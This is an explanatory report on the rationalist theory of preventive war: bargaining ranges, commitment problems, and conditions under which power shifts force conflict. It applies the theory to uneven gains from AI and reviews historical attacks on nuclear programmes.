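# Uneven gains from AI and the risk of preventive war

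## Why would a state go to war because a rival is about to grow stronger?

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be in a worse position later. Historians and political scientists have long studied such wars, mostly in connection with armies, railways, economies and nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) may create a new case. If it brings large gains in power, and some states or people obtain them well before others, those left waiting may have reason to fight before the gap opens. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash distinguish two motives. A state might fight to secure the advantages of advanced AI for itself, or to deny them to a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, includes a higher risk of preventive war among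 the possible consequences of powerful AI.

The reasoning behind this worry is older than AI and does not depend on it.

### Preventive and pre-emptive war

A power shift is a change in each side's odds of winning a war, and therefore in what each can demand in peacetime. The rising state is the one about to gain relative power, and the declining state is the one about to lose it. A declining state can still be rich, and it is usually the stronger of the two when it considers preventive war, which is why fighting early appeals to it.

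Levy's *Preventive War* sums up the motive as "better now than later". A state with this motive faces no imminent attack but wants a war soon to avoid a worse war, or a worse peace, some years on. A state that pre-empts, by contrast, believes that the other side is about to attack and wants to strike first. It would prefer no war but thinks it has no choice. Who fires first does not determine which kind of war it is. On Levy's reading, German leaders in 1914 wanted to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that Russia would take the blame.

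Preventive attack is a wider term than preventive war. It covers any hostile act, from sabotage to missile strikes, meant to stop a rival's expected gain. Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was a preventive attack that did not lead to a war. Levy cautions that wars have several causes and can think of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself.

### Why war is a puzzle

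Wars destroy lives and wealth, and both sides know this beforehand. The central question of *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is why they don't avoid the destruction by agreeing in advance on something like the result the war would produce. Some leaders are irrational, and some enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon accepted that these things matter, but they don't explain why two rational governments that take all the losses into account would still fight.

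Suppose that States A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. War is worth 50 to A (60% of 100, less 10) and 30 to B (40% of 100, less 10). A prefers a peaceful division if it gets more than 50, and B prefers one if it gets more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to war.

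That set of divisions is the bargaining range. In general, if the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, and war costs the two states *a* and *b*, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so there is room for agreement whenever war costs anything, and more room when it costs more.

The result assumes that neither government seeks out risk for its own sake and that the prize can be split. A throne or a holy city may be hard to split, but Fearon thought that states could nearly always get around this with money, concessions on other issues, or even a lottery. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting over them. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) pointed out that a lottery with the same odds as a war, but none of its costs, is better for both sides even when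 the prize can't be divided. But the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand over the prize. Powell therefore treated indivisible prizes as one more case in which states cannot bind themselves to a deal, which left private information and commitment problems as the only two basic reasons for bargaining to fail.

### When each side knows something the other does not

Private information is anything relevant to the war that one side knows and the other doesn't, such as the quality of its troops, its plan of attack, or how long its people would put up with the fighting. Say that A and B each believe they would win eight times in ten, so at least one of them must be wrong. Each values war at 70 and will take nothing less in a settlement. Together they need 140, but there is only 100 to share.

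The two states could tell each other how strong they are, but each has a reason to exaggerate to get better terms, so neither can simply believe the other. Sometimes revealing the truth would also weaken a state. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russians thought little of Japan's forces. As Fearon points out, they would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced that its forces were better than they thought. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that would have made winning harder.

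### When neither side can trust the deal

Two governments with the same information can still go to war because of a commitment problem. Both prefer some deal to fighting, but one of them will later have reason to break it, and no court or police force above states can enforce it.

Fearon's simplest illustration is a pair of gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to leave him alone. The earlier numbers can illustrate this logic of pre-emption. Suppose A wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and 45% if B does. A will then hold its fire only if a peaceful division gives it at least 65. B could get 45 by striking first, so it will leave A no more than 55. No division keeps both of them from attacking, even though both would still prefer many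 divisions to a war.

Preventive war needs no advantage in striking first. All it needs is a power shift that both sides can see coming.

In a hypothetical case, two states divide the tolls from a strait each year. The declining state has the better navy and would have a 60% chance of winning a war today. The rising state is building ships that will be ready next year, which will cut the declining state's chance to 30%. A war at either date would cost each side the equivalent of 10% of the tolls, and the winner would keep the strait permanently. Both states know all of this.

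The rising state wants to avoid a war this year, while it is weak, so it offers a treaty that fixes the present division of the tolls permanently. But once its ships are ready, it could expect 60 out of every 100 from fighting, so it will have no reason to go on accepting less and will ask to reopen the treaty. The declining state will give way, because a war at those odds would be worth only 20 to it. It can hope for at most 40 under the new treaty, which is less than the 50 it can expect from a war today.

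The rising state might offer to give up all of this year's tolls, but that would not make up for the declining state's poor share in every later year. The declining state cannot protect itself by threatening to fight next year if its neighbour asks for more, because the neighbour knows that by then it will prefer to give way. So the declining state attacks now, and both states end up worse off than they would have been under an enforceable treaty. Whether the shift in power leads to war depends on how large and fast it is compared with what the states would lose by fighting.

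Powell found that the same mechanism underlies the gunslingers' problem, in which each side gains an advantage by striking first. A state that delays an attack to keep negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

Some experimental evidence supports this theory. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage the rising player made an offer, and the declining player could accept it or fight. The rising player's odds of winning a fight improved between the stages. Fights were rarer when the power shift was smaller and when the rising player could bind itself, as the theory predicts. Communication also reduced the number of fights, which fits less neatly, since under the strict theory a promise that nobody can enforce should change nothing. Perhaps people keep their word more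 often than the model allows. Players also have far less at stake than governments do, so it would be rash to expect the same good faith between states.

### The fear of a worse peace

As Fearon stresses, the declining state in this story fears the peace it will have to accept later. It does not expect an invasion, because war will still be costly next year and the rising state will still prefer to get its way without one. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over a country that relied on oil. Levy's longer list of fears includes lost leverage, growing demands, and a later war on worse terms. The fear of a later war matters more when the declining state is unsure what its rival wants.

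For the same reason, a rising state cannot calm its rival by sincerely saying that it wants to avoid war. The rising state in the story means it, but will reopen the treaty anyway, because wanting to avoid war does not mean being willing to give up a better share. Fearon thought Russia was in this position before 1914. It might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary and Germany that it would not push too hard in the Balkans once it had grown stronger, but everyone could see that such a promise was unenforceable, so there was little point in proposing it. Even if a leader honestly intends to take nothing more, successors may think differently.

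The remedy depends on which of the two reasons is pushing governments towards war. Better information should help if they misjudge each other, but if the problem is commitment, it may not help and can even make things worse. Powell's example is Britain in 1939. The British government was uncertain about Hitler's aims through most of the 1930s, and it moved towards war as it grew more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy.

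### Where AI comes in

Today's leading AI systems learn from data instead of following rules that programmers write. Training them takes large amounts of computing power, or compute, which developers measure in operations or in the number of specialised chips they run in data centres. AI capability means what a system can do, and so what its owner can do with it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the term for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few think it is already here.

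A gain in AI capability, such as a system that proves theorems or writes software, shifts bargaining power between states only if it changes how a war would go, through better weapons, stronger cyberattacks, faster research or a much larger economy. This may take time. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they have any effect.

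Such gains might reach some states well before others, partly because AI helps to build AI. Coding agents already do much of the engineering work on new systems, and if each generation speeds up the next, a small lead could grow quickly. The gains might also be staggered because only those with enough chips can train and run the strongest systems, and because developers can keep their best models for internal use while everyone else works with older ones.

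The first to gain could be a state, and most of the literature focuses on the United States and China. It could also be a company, whose lead would strengthen its home state only as far as the government there could make use of it. Smaller groups and individuals could gain too. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that the main threat from AGI is the spread of biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and of tools for mass subversion, to individuals and non-state groups. The bargaining model does not apply unchanged to companies, groups and individuals, because it describes states with no authority above them, whereas people and companies mostly live under governments that can enforce a contract.

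Both reasons for bargaining failure seem to apply between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the case for each (it uses "pre-emptive" to mean preventive). Satellites can spot a data centre and give some idea of its size, but they cannot show which algorithms are running inside or how capable the resulting system is, though a well-placed spy might find out. Two governments with the same facts could still interpret them differently because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles, and the tests of its abilities are imprecise.

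The commitment problem could be more severe than in any earlier case. The LessWrong essay considers a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. States that break treaties ordinarily lose some trade and some allies. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would lose nothing that mattered, so its earlier promises would not bind it. The essay gives a state that developed superintelligence alone a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. That figure is one writer's judgement, with no model behind it, and much of the argument depends on it. If the likely lead is smaller or shorter, the problem is closer to the ordinary kind that states have often managed without war.

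Governments will act on what they believe about all this, whether or not they are right. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a disarming first strike with the help of AGI may be a technical fantasy, but the fear that a rival is close to being able to launch one could still lead to an attack. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, sees the greatest danger in a long period before AGI arrives when states are guessing at each other's progress, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. This is a good answer to the problem of private information but a much weaker one to the commitment problem, because a government that could see its rival's progress clearly might only become more certain that it was about to fall behind.

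## How large and how fast must a gain be before waiting looks worse than fighting?

The two states that shared the tolls of a strait might have stayed at peace if the rising state had built its ships more slowly, or if both had expected a more destructive war. Waiting looks worse than fighting when the declining state would get more from war today than any peaceful deal could give it.

### The condition

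Suppose two states share a good that yields 1 unit, such as a year's tolls, in every period. Both care less about later periods than about the present one, so they multiply a unit's value by a discount factor, *d*, for each period they must wait. With *d* = 0.9, a unit due next period is worth 0.9 today and one due the period after is worth 0.81. The endless stream is worth 1/(1 − *d*), or 10 units.

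The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*. By period *t* its chance will have fallen by *D*(*t*). The winner of a war takes the whole stream from then on and the loser gets nothing. Fighting also costs the declining state *c* and the rising state *k*, and each pays once. For the declining state, then, a war today is worth

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

Peace could give it a good deal, because the rising state could hand over everything until period *t*. At that point, however, the rising state will have a better chance of winning, 1 − *p* + *D*(*t*), and will not settle for less than it could get by fighting, whatever it promised earlier. Seen from today, that amount shrinks by the factor *d*ᵗ. The declining state can hope for at most the rest of the stream:

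1/(1 − *d*) − *d*ᵗ × [(1 − *p* + *D*(*t*))/(1 − *d*) − *k*].

If war today is worth more than this, no peaceful deal will satisfy the declining state. Multiplying both expressions by (1 − *d*), which turns totals into averages per period, and rearranging them gives the condition. A power shift forces war if, for some period *t*,

*d*ᵗ × *D*(*t*) > (1 − *d*ᵗ)(1 − *p*) + (1 − *d*)(*c* + *d*ᵗ × *k*).

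The left side is the size of the fall, discounted for the time it takes to arrive. On the right, (1 − *d*ᵗ)(1 − *p*) is what the rising state can concede in advance. Its share at today's odds is roughly 1 − *p*, and it can give that up in every period before *t*, so a later shift leaves more time for concessions. The remaining term is both sides' losses from war, spread over all periods.

Powell derived a single-step version of this condition, in which war follows when the shift from one period to the next is larger than the width of the bargaining range, here *c* + *k*. Setting *t* = 1 in the condition gives exactly Powell's inequality. An earlier and more general proof, in Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), also covers shifts that depend on chance, using the expected shift. Colin Krainin's *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) found that a decline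 over many periods can cause war even when each step is too small to do so alone. The condition therefore has to hold for only one *t*, which may be several periods away.

### The same gain at different speeds

Suppose that AI, or anything else, will cut the declining state's chance of winning from 60% to 30%. Let *d* be 0.9 and let war cost each side 0.5, which is half a year's tolls, or 5% of the whole stream's value of 10. War today is worth 5.5 to the declining state (60% of 10, less 0.5).

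If the entire fall comes next period, the rising state will be able to get 6.5 by fighting then, which is worth 5.85 today. That leaves at most 4.15 for the declining state, even if it collects every toll in the meantime, so it does better to fight now. At these costs, any single fall of more than 15 percentage points would have the same effect.

If the fall comes in three steps of 10 points, no single step is large enough to give a government that looks only one period ahead a reason to attack. Even after two steps, the total is 0.162, just short of the 0.167 threshold. Over three periods, though, the most the declining state can get from peace is 5.26, less than the 5.5 it gets from fighting, so it still fights.

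Six steps of 5 points take twice as long to reach the same odds, and they do not force war. The tightest limit on what is available through peace is about 6.36, in the second and third periods. The rising state stays fairly weak for longer, so it can compensate its rival for longer before its own demands grow. Proposals to release AI capability more slowly rely on the same reasoning.

If both states gain but their odds of winning a war don't change, the left side of the condition is zero, and the right side is positive as long as war costs anything.

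| How the gain arrives | Period tested | Left side | Right side | Does it force war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fall of 0.30 | 1 | 0.270 | 0.135 | Yes |
| Three falls of 0.10 | 3 | 0.219 | 0.195 | Yes |
| Six falls of 0.05 | 3 | 0.109 | 0.195 | No, nor in any other period |
| Equal gains, same odds | 1 | 0 | 0.135 | No, nor in any other period |
| One fall of 0.30, war costs each side 5 | 1 | 0.270 | 0.990 | No |

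Adding the same amount to both sides' forces usually changes the odds of winning. If those odds depend on the ratio of forces, a state with 6 units against 4 wins 60% of the time, but only 53% of the time after each side adds 10 units. Doubling both sides' forces would keep the odds at 60%, but the new weapons might still give an advantage to whoever strikes first. In Powell's model, if war destroys a tenth of the disputed good, patient states will fight once striking first rather than second improves a state's odds by more than about 11 percentage points.

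### Costlier wars and more patient governments

The last row of the table repeats the sudden fall of 30 points but multiplies the cost of war by ten. War today is then worth only 1 to the declining state, while peace could give it as much as 8.2. The sudden fall stops forcing war once each side's cost passes about 1.2, or 12% of the value of the stream. Above about 2.6, even a fall from a 60% chance of winning to certain defeat would not force war. Nuclear weapons are the obvious way for costs to get this high, unless a lead in AI could overcome those weapons.

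Patience has the opposite effect. If *d* rises to 0.99, making the stream worth 100, and each side's war cost stays at 5% of it, the six small falls now easily force war (0.282 against 0.120 at the sixth period). To a patient government, six generous years matter little compared with a permanently worse position. So no fixed number of years makes a shift slow enough to be safe, because the answer depends on how heavily governments discount the future. Nobody can measure that directly, and it may change with the next leader.

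The result also depends on how the model counts the cost of war. If states are very patient, a one-off cost is trivial compared with an endless stream of benefits, so almost any lasting shift would be worth a war. Powell raised this problem about a related model of Fearon's and suggested that it might be more natural to assume that war permanently destroys a fixed fraction *s* of the good. Very patient states would then fight over a shift of size *D* if *D*(1 − *s*) > *s*. A sudden fall of 30 points would force war only if the war destroyed less than about 23% of the good. This version seems to suit wars that wreck cities and industries better, while a one-off cost suits a short campaign from which both economies soon recover.

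### Why passing the test does not guarantee peace

When the condition fails, some peaceful deal is possible, but the two states still have to reach it and carry it out, and the payments may be very large. With a single fall of 14 points, just under the limit of 15, the rising state can keep the peace only by giving up at least 91% of the first year's tolls, even though its rival would win a war only 60% of the time. A government that proposed this would have to explain at home why a rising country was giving up so much.

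Private information can also prevent a deal if the declining state expects to lose more power than its rival thinks it will, and so finds a sincere offer far too small.

### Bargaining over strength itself

So far the rising state has offered only tolls, but it could also offer to give up some of the ships or bases that are about to shift the odds. Chadefaux (2011) examines this option in *Bargaining over power*, using a model in which each proposal divides both the disputed territory and the military resources that determine the next period's chances of winning. In that model war never breaks out, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. In the example with one fall of 30 points, the rising state would only have to scale back its shipbuilding enough to reduce the expected fall to 15 points.

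States have made such deals. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets when American shipbuilding threatened to overtake the Royal Navy. The treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the French fleet at two thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking an attack. After Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, the two restored the balance in 1772 by taking land from Poland, which shows that a deal between rivals can badly harm a third state. Chadefaux suspects that many more shifts in power never happened because the rising state foresaw the reaction and held back. This is plausible but hard to test, because the evidence for it is an absence of both wars and treaties.

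Sometimes the disputed good is itself a source of strength. A state that gives up territory, for example, loses people and factories, which leaves it weaker when it faces the next demand. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that such a state need not fight at the first demand, provided that small concessions change the odds of winning a war only slightly. In his model, the side making demands repeatedly asks for just enough to leave the other indifferent between conceding and fighting. Each demand is smaller when the states are more patient.

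This kind of peace can end badly for the weaker side. If territory has only a modest effect on the odds of winning a war, the concessions lead to a stable and roughly balanced division. If it has a strong effect, the concessions can continue without war until the weaker state has almost or entirely disappeared.

A sudden jump in the odds of winning a war can break the pattern. Once an army holds a mountain pass, the country behind it may be much easier to conquer, and dividing the territory into smaller concessions can't prevent that jump. How big the jump must be to cause war depends on which side has more bargaining power. Powell calculated that if the state demanding change also makes all the offers, patient states may fight over a jump of any size. If the other side makes the offers and war destroys a fifth of the disputed good, the jump has to exceed 25 percentage points.

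Chadefaux gave several reasons why negotiations over strength might fail. Some capabilities cannot be divided, and a first nuclear weapon is the clearest case. Others, such as knowledge, morale and training, are hard to transfer or give up. Economic growth strengthens a country but also makes its people better off, so China, in his example, might refuse to slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. A rising state that cares little about the future will not make large sacrifices today for later gains. A state that disarms to satisfy one rival may also become vulnerable to another.

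AI raises several of these difficulties at once. A state can limit or dismantle chips and data centres, as it can battleships, but it cannot give back a training method once its engineers have learned it. Chadefaux's general answer is that immaterial strengths matter mostly in combination with material ones, so limiting the material part can be enough. For AI, this would mean limiting compute. Such a limit would gradually become less effective if better algorithms kept reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a deal designed for today's systems would need regular revision.

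### Build-ups that rivals can see, and those they cannot

The condition treats a power shift as something that just happens, like population growth. But many shifts come from a decision to arm, and a state considering arming can anticipate its rival's response. Debs and Monteiro (2014) showed in *Known Unknowns* that if the rival can see the build-up and attack before it is complete, the threat of preventive war deters the build-up, and peace holds.

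In the example with the sudden fall, the weaker state could expect 3.5 from a war today (40% of 10, less 0.5), so even without arming it never has to accept less than that in peace. If it openly began a programme that would add 30 percentage points to its chances of winning, its rival would attack at once. The weaker state would end up with 3.5 minus whatever it had spent on the programme, so it has no reason to start one.

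The same programme is very attractive if the weaker state can keep it secret until it is finished, because that state can then expect at least 6.5. Its rival knows this, so finding no evidence of a programme does little to reassure it. Debs and Monteiro concluded that a strong state may attack on suspicion alone, and that some of its targets will not have been arming. They used the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an illustration. In their model, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming.

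AI capability falls partly into both categories. Much of it comes from companies that develop products for commercial reasons, and the threat of war may do little to deter them. A government can also choose to fund a military system. The threat is a weak deterrent there too, because the government can hide the system in an ordinary data centre and a rival might not notice in time.

### Waiting until the last moment

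In the simple examples, the declining state attacks immediately. Real governments often watch a rival's programme for years, and the condition can explain why. Suppose that a single fall of 30 points is due in four periods and nothing changes before then. War is not yet necessary (0.197 against 0.220), because the rising state has enough time to compensate its rival. One period later, with the fall three periods away, war becomes necessary (0.219 against 0.195). A distant shift can therefore make war unavoidable before the shift arrives, even if war is not necessary today. Ruling out war requires testing the condition at the start of every period. The examples with six small falls and with a costlier war pass the test each time.

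Uncertainty gives another reason to wait, because attacking early means accepting definite losses to stop something that might never happen. Suppose the rival's programme will either succeed next period or fail, and success would mean a fall of 30 points. The chance of success must then exceed one half before the expected shift is large enough to force war.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state that can invest in nuclear weapons and another that observes its efforts imperfectly. If no deal is available, the observer waits until success seems imminent before it attacks. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the observer finds out. Sometimes the programme succeeds before the observer reacts, and sometimes the observer overestimates its progress and starts a war by mistake. In the model, once the weapon exists, the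 two states bargain on the new terms and do not fight, because there is no longer a shift in power to prevent.

Waiting also affects when the two sides can negotiate. In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that a deal to stop a nuclear programme is most likely either early, while the programme is rudimentary, or late, when success seems near. Only sanctions back an early deal. The threat of immediate conflict backs a late one, but its terms must also be more generous. A state that expects the more generous offer will reject the early one and continue its programme. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the 2016 model, warns that measures against proliferation, such as better intelligence, sabotage or a stronger ability to strike, may discourage some states from seeking the bomb but encourage others.

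A nuclear programme has a recognisable threshold, the first working weapon, but AI development may not. If AI capability grows through a long series of improvements, a rival state will struggle to tell when the decisive one is close, and could wait too long or attack far too early. A rival that does believe in a threshold, such as the point when AI systems can improve themselves without human help, might treat it much like a first bomb.

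### Objections to the model

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, although no real state is one. Powell himself showed how much this can matter. Suppose a country would win a war 60% of the time and war destroys a fifth of the good. A unified country would accept any settlement that gave it more than 48% of the good, and its opponent would concede up to 68%, so both would prefer a wide range of settlements to war.

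Now suppose the country is run by a faction that keeps four fifths of the country's share while it holds power and one fifth if it loses power. It has a 50% chance of staying in office under peace and a 90% chance after a victory. The faction can then expect half of what the country gets in a settlement, but 74% of what it gets by winning. It will refuse any settlement that gives the country less than 71%, and the opponent will not go above 68%. The two countries fight, even though their relative power is not changing, because the faction that would gain from peace cannot promise to look after the one that would lose office.

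A second assumption, that war settles matters permanently, makes fighting look more useful than it often is. Suppose the winner of a war gets 70% of the good from then on and the loser keeps 30%. The 30-point fall in the odds then moves each side's expected share by only 12 points, and the sudden shift that forced war at a cost of 0.5 no longer does (0.108 against 0.141). A bombing raid that sets a programme back by two years settles even less. The condition is most convincing for wars of conquest, and it exaggerates the appeal of attacks that only delay a programme.

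Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make the deeper criticism that the usual models of the commitment problem explain why fighting starts but not how it removes the cause. They argue that these models therefore fail to meet the historian Geoffrey Blainey's standard that a theory of war should also explain peace. In the simplest version, war ends the mistrust by eliminating one side, but most losing states survive and may rise again.

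Real wars also look unlike a single gamble. Fearon observes in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that in many wars, leaders on both sides seem to decide to fight for a while and see how it goes, making few serious offers in the meantime. Sometimes this supports the theory, since offers have little point if nobody could enforce the result. But governments that learn from the early fighting can stop before they suffer the full losses of a longer war, so it is too simple to treat those losses as a fixed amount.

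The condition can also miss wars that happen without a power shift. Deterring a rival takes continual spending on soldiers, weapons and research, and Powell showed that a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence permanently. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of matching the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into war or dictatorship, even though he apparently expected deterrence to work. In Powell's model, if two very patient states together spend 15% of their resources on deterring each other, and a war would destroy only 10%, at least one of them would rather fight. Two rivals whose AI capabilities grew at exactly the same pace would see no shift in power between them, but one could still come to prefer war if keeping up became expensive enough.

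## How often have power shifts led to preventive war?

Historians can name many wars that a government started because it expected a rival to grow stronger. Establishing how often power shifts lead to such wars is harder, because it also requires counting the shifts that ended peacefully, which attract far less attention.

### Counting wars and counting power shifts

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classes roughly 23 of the 79 wars between states since Napoleon, or about 29%, as pre-emptive or preventive. The figure combines two different motives. Because it is a share of wars, it also doesn't show how likely a particular power shift is to cause one.

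Estimating how likely a power shift is to lead to preventive war requires comparing states that fought with states that did not. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, made the first general statistical attempt. He defined the preventive motive in measurable terms, recorded how often it was present when wars broke out, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. He found that the motive was common but had no consistent effect, which suggests that many states have a reason to fight early but do not act on it.

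Levy suspects that the measurements are partly to blame. Studies like Lemke's usually combine population, industry and armed forces into a single index of power, which captures slow changes better than sudden ones. An index of population and steel output barely registers the completion of a railway or an arms purchase, but both have alarmed rival states. Japan went to war in 1904 partly because Russia was about to finish the Trans-Siberian railway, which would let it send far more troops to East Asia. Egypt's purchase of Czech arms in 1955 similarly alarmed Israel.

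The theory is also about what leaders expect, but most data record only what later happened. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) uses a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, and treats the forecasts as a proxy for leaders' expectations. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it. This test matches the theory more closely than Lemke's, and its result supports the theory. But a forecast based on past trends would probably miss a sudden breakthrough too, and leaders at the time may have expected something quite different from what the model forecast.

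*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) adds the theoretical result that unlikely but extreme power shifts are the most dangerous kind. It also extends Lemke's data on major powers from 1816 to 1992, but this evidence supports a different claim, that war becomes more likely when states pay higher interest on their debts.

### Declining great powers

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that the largest wars typically begin when a dominant military power expects a steep and lasting decline. His main evidence is Germany, whose leaders feared Russia's growth before both world wars. Copeland gives a similar account of Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. As Levy summarises it, trade restrictions threatened to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed, and its leaders preferred a desperate war to a slow decline. Japan is an unusual case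 because it was the weaker side.

In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison found 16 cases over the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. Commentators often apply the resulting 75% rate to the United States and China.

Copeland's and Allison's arguments need different kinds of evidence. Copeland starts from major wars and asks who began them and why, which can show that decline matters but not how likely a declining state is to fight. Allison's method can produce a rate at which power shifts end in war, but that rate depends heavily on which cases he included. Because there are only 16, replacing four of the wars with peaceful transitions would cut the rate from 75% to 50%.

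Critics have questioned several of Allison's choices. Joseph Nye pointed out that Germany had already passed Britain in industrial strength by 1900, and that Germany's own fear of Russia helped to cause the war in 1914, which makes Germany a declining state as well as a rising one. Allison also includes wars regardless of who started them or why, so his total is not a count of preventive wars. His two cases since 1945, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, both ended without war. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons during the Cold War, while in the German case Britain and France had them but Germany did not.

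Some declining powers chose not to fight. Britain accepted the rise of the United States at the end of the nineteenth century. In 1936, when German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland, Britain and France still had the stronger position but did not attack. Levy cites research suggesting that both feared that attacking would lose them public support at home and create an unstable peace. British leaders in the 1930s also expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. A state has much less reason to fight over a temporary shift, because it can hope for better terms later.

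### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes offer a cleaner test than the rise of whole economies, because researchers can identify when the feared shift happens and list most of the states that tried to build a bomb. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared these programmes with the outbreak of armed conflicts across many countries and found that a state's risk of being attacked grew as it came closer to having the bomb.

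In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. This was more likely when the two states had fought violently in the past, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign-policy interests were very different. The coefficient for past violence is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. According to FORRT's online atlas of replications, other researchers obtained the same result from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the finding on new cases.

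In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps noted in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities had occurred since 1941, both by Israel against states it had fought several times. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries then exchanged air and missile strikes in April and October 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites eight months later. This sequence fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's theory, but a single case is weak evidence for it.

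In the working-paper version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Yet Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes several governments that held back for these reasons. India planned raids on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s but worried about condemnation abroad, and the United States judged that the military consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe.

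One possible explanation is that the statistical study groups attacks together with plans that governments considered but dropped. A government may draw up a plan because it faces a grave threat, then decide whether to carry it out based on what it expects to lose. The study also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks.

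### Where governments attacked and where they held back

| Target | Feared shift | Visibility | Could an attack work? | Feared retaliation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Loss of the American nuclear monopoly, then of American safety from attack | Poor | Only by winning a general war | Conquest of western Europe; later, atomic attack | US held back |
| China, 1963–64 | A small arsenal in hostile hands | Partial | Probably a few years' delay | A wider war in Asia | US held back |
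| Iraq, 1981 | A bomb some years away | Good | Yes, with one main target | Limited | Israel attacked |
| Syria, 2007 | A source of plutonium for bombs | Poor until shortly before | Yes, with one main target | Limited | Israel attacked; US declined |
| Iraq, 2003 | The return of an old programme | Poor, and badly misread | Yes, by invasion | Chemical or biological weapons | US and allies invaded |
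| Iran, June 2025 | A bomb within months of a decision to build | Good at declared sites | Partly | Missiles and threats to shipping | Israel and US attacked |
| Iran, from February 2026 | The recovery of a damaged programme | Poor | Doubtful | Missiles and threats to shipping | US and Israel attacked |

The United States did not attack to prevent the largest of these shifts, the Soviet Union's acquisition of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it had about nine atomic bombs and little idea where most Soviet nuclear sites were. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, and three weeks later the CIA was still circulating an estimate that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. A small raid could not have stopped a programme that analysts understood so poorly. The alternative was a general war, in which the Red Army might have overrun western Europe.

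Some Americans wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, publicly called for one in 1950, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that many officials in these years worried about losing nuclear superiority. NSC-68, the policy review that Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, nevertheless rejected preventive war. Its drafters doubted that an atomic attack alone would make Moscow surrender, and thought that many Americans would find the idea repugnant. The United States built hydrogen bombs and strengthened its alliances instead, and by early 1955 its official security policy ruled out preventive war.

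China's bomb threatened a smaller shift in power, because the United States already faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. Kennedy still took the danger seriously, and according to Fuhrmann his options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. An American envoy also sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action but made no progress. In 1964 a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance too little to justify the risks of an attack. Analysts could see some of the programme from the air but wrongly expected a plutonium bomb. China tested a uranium bomb that October.

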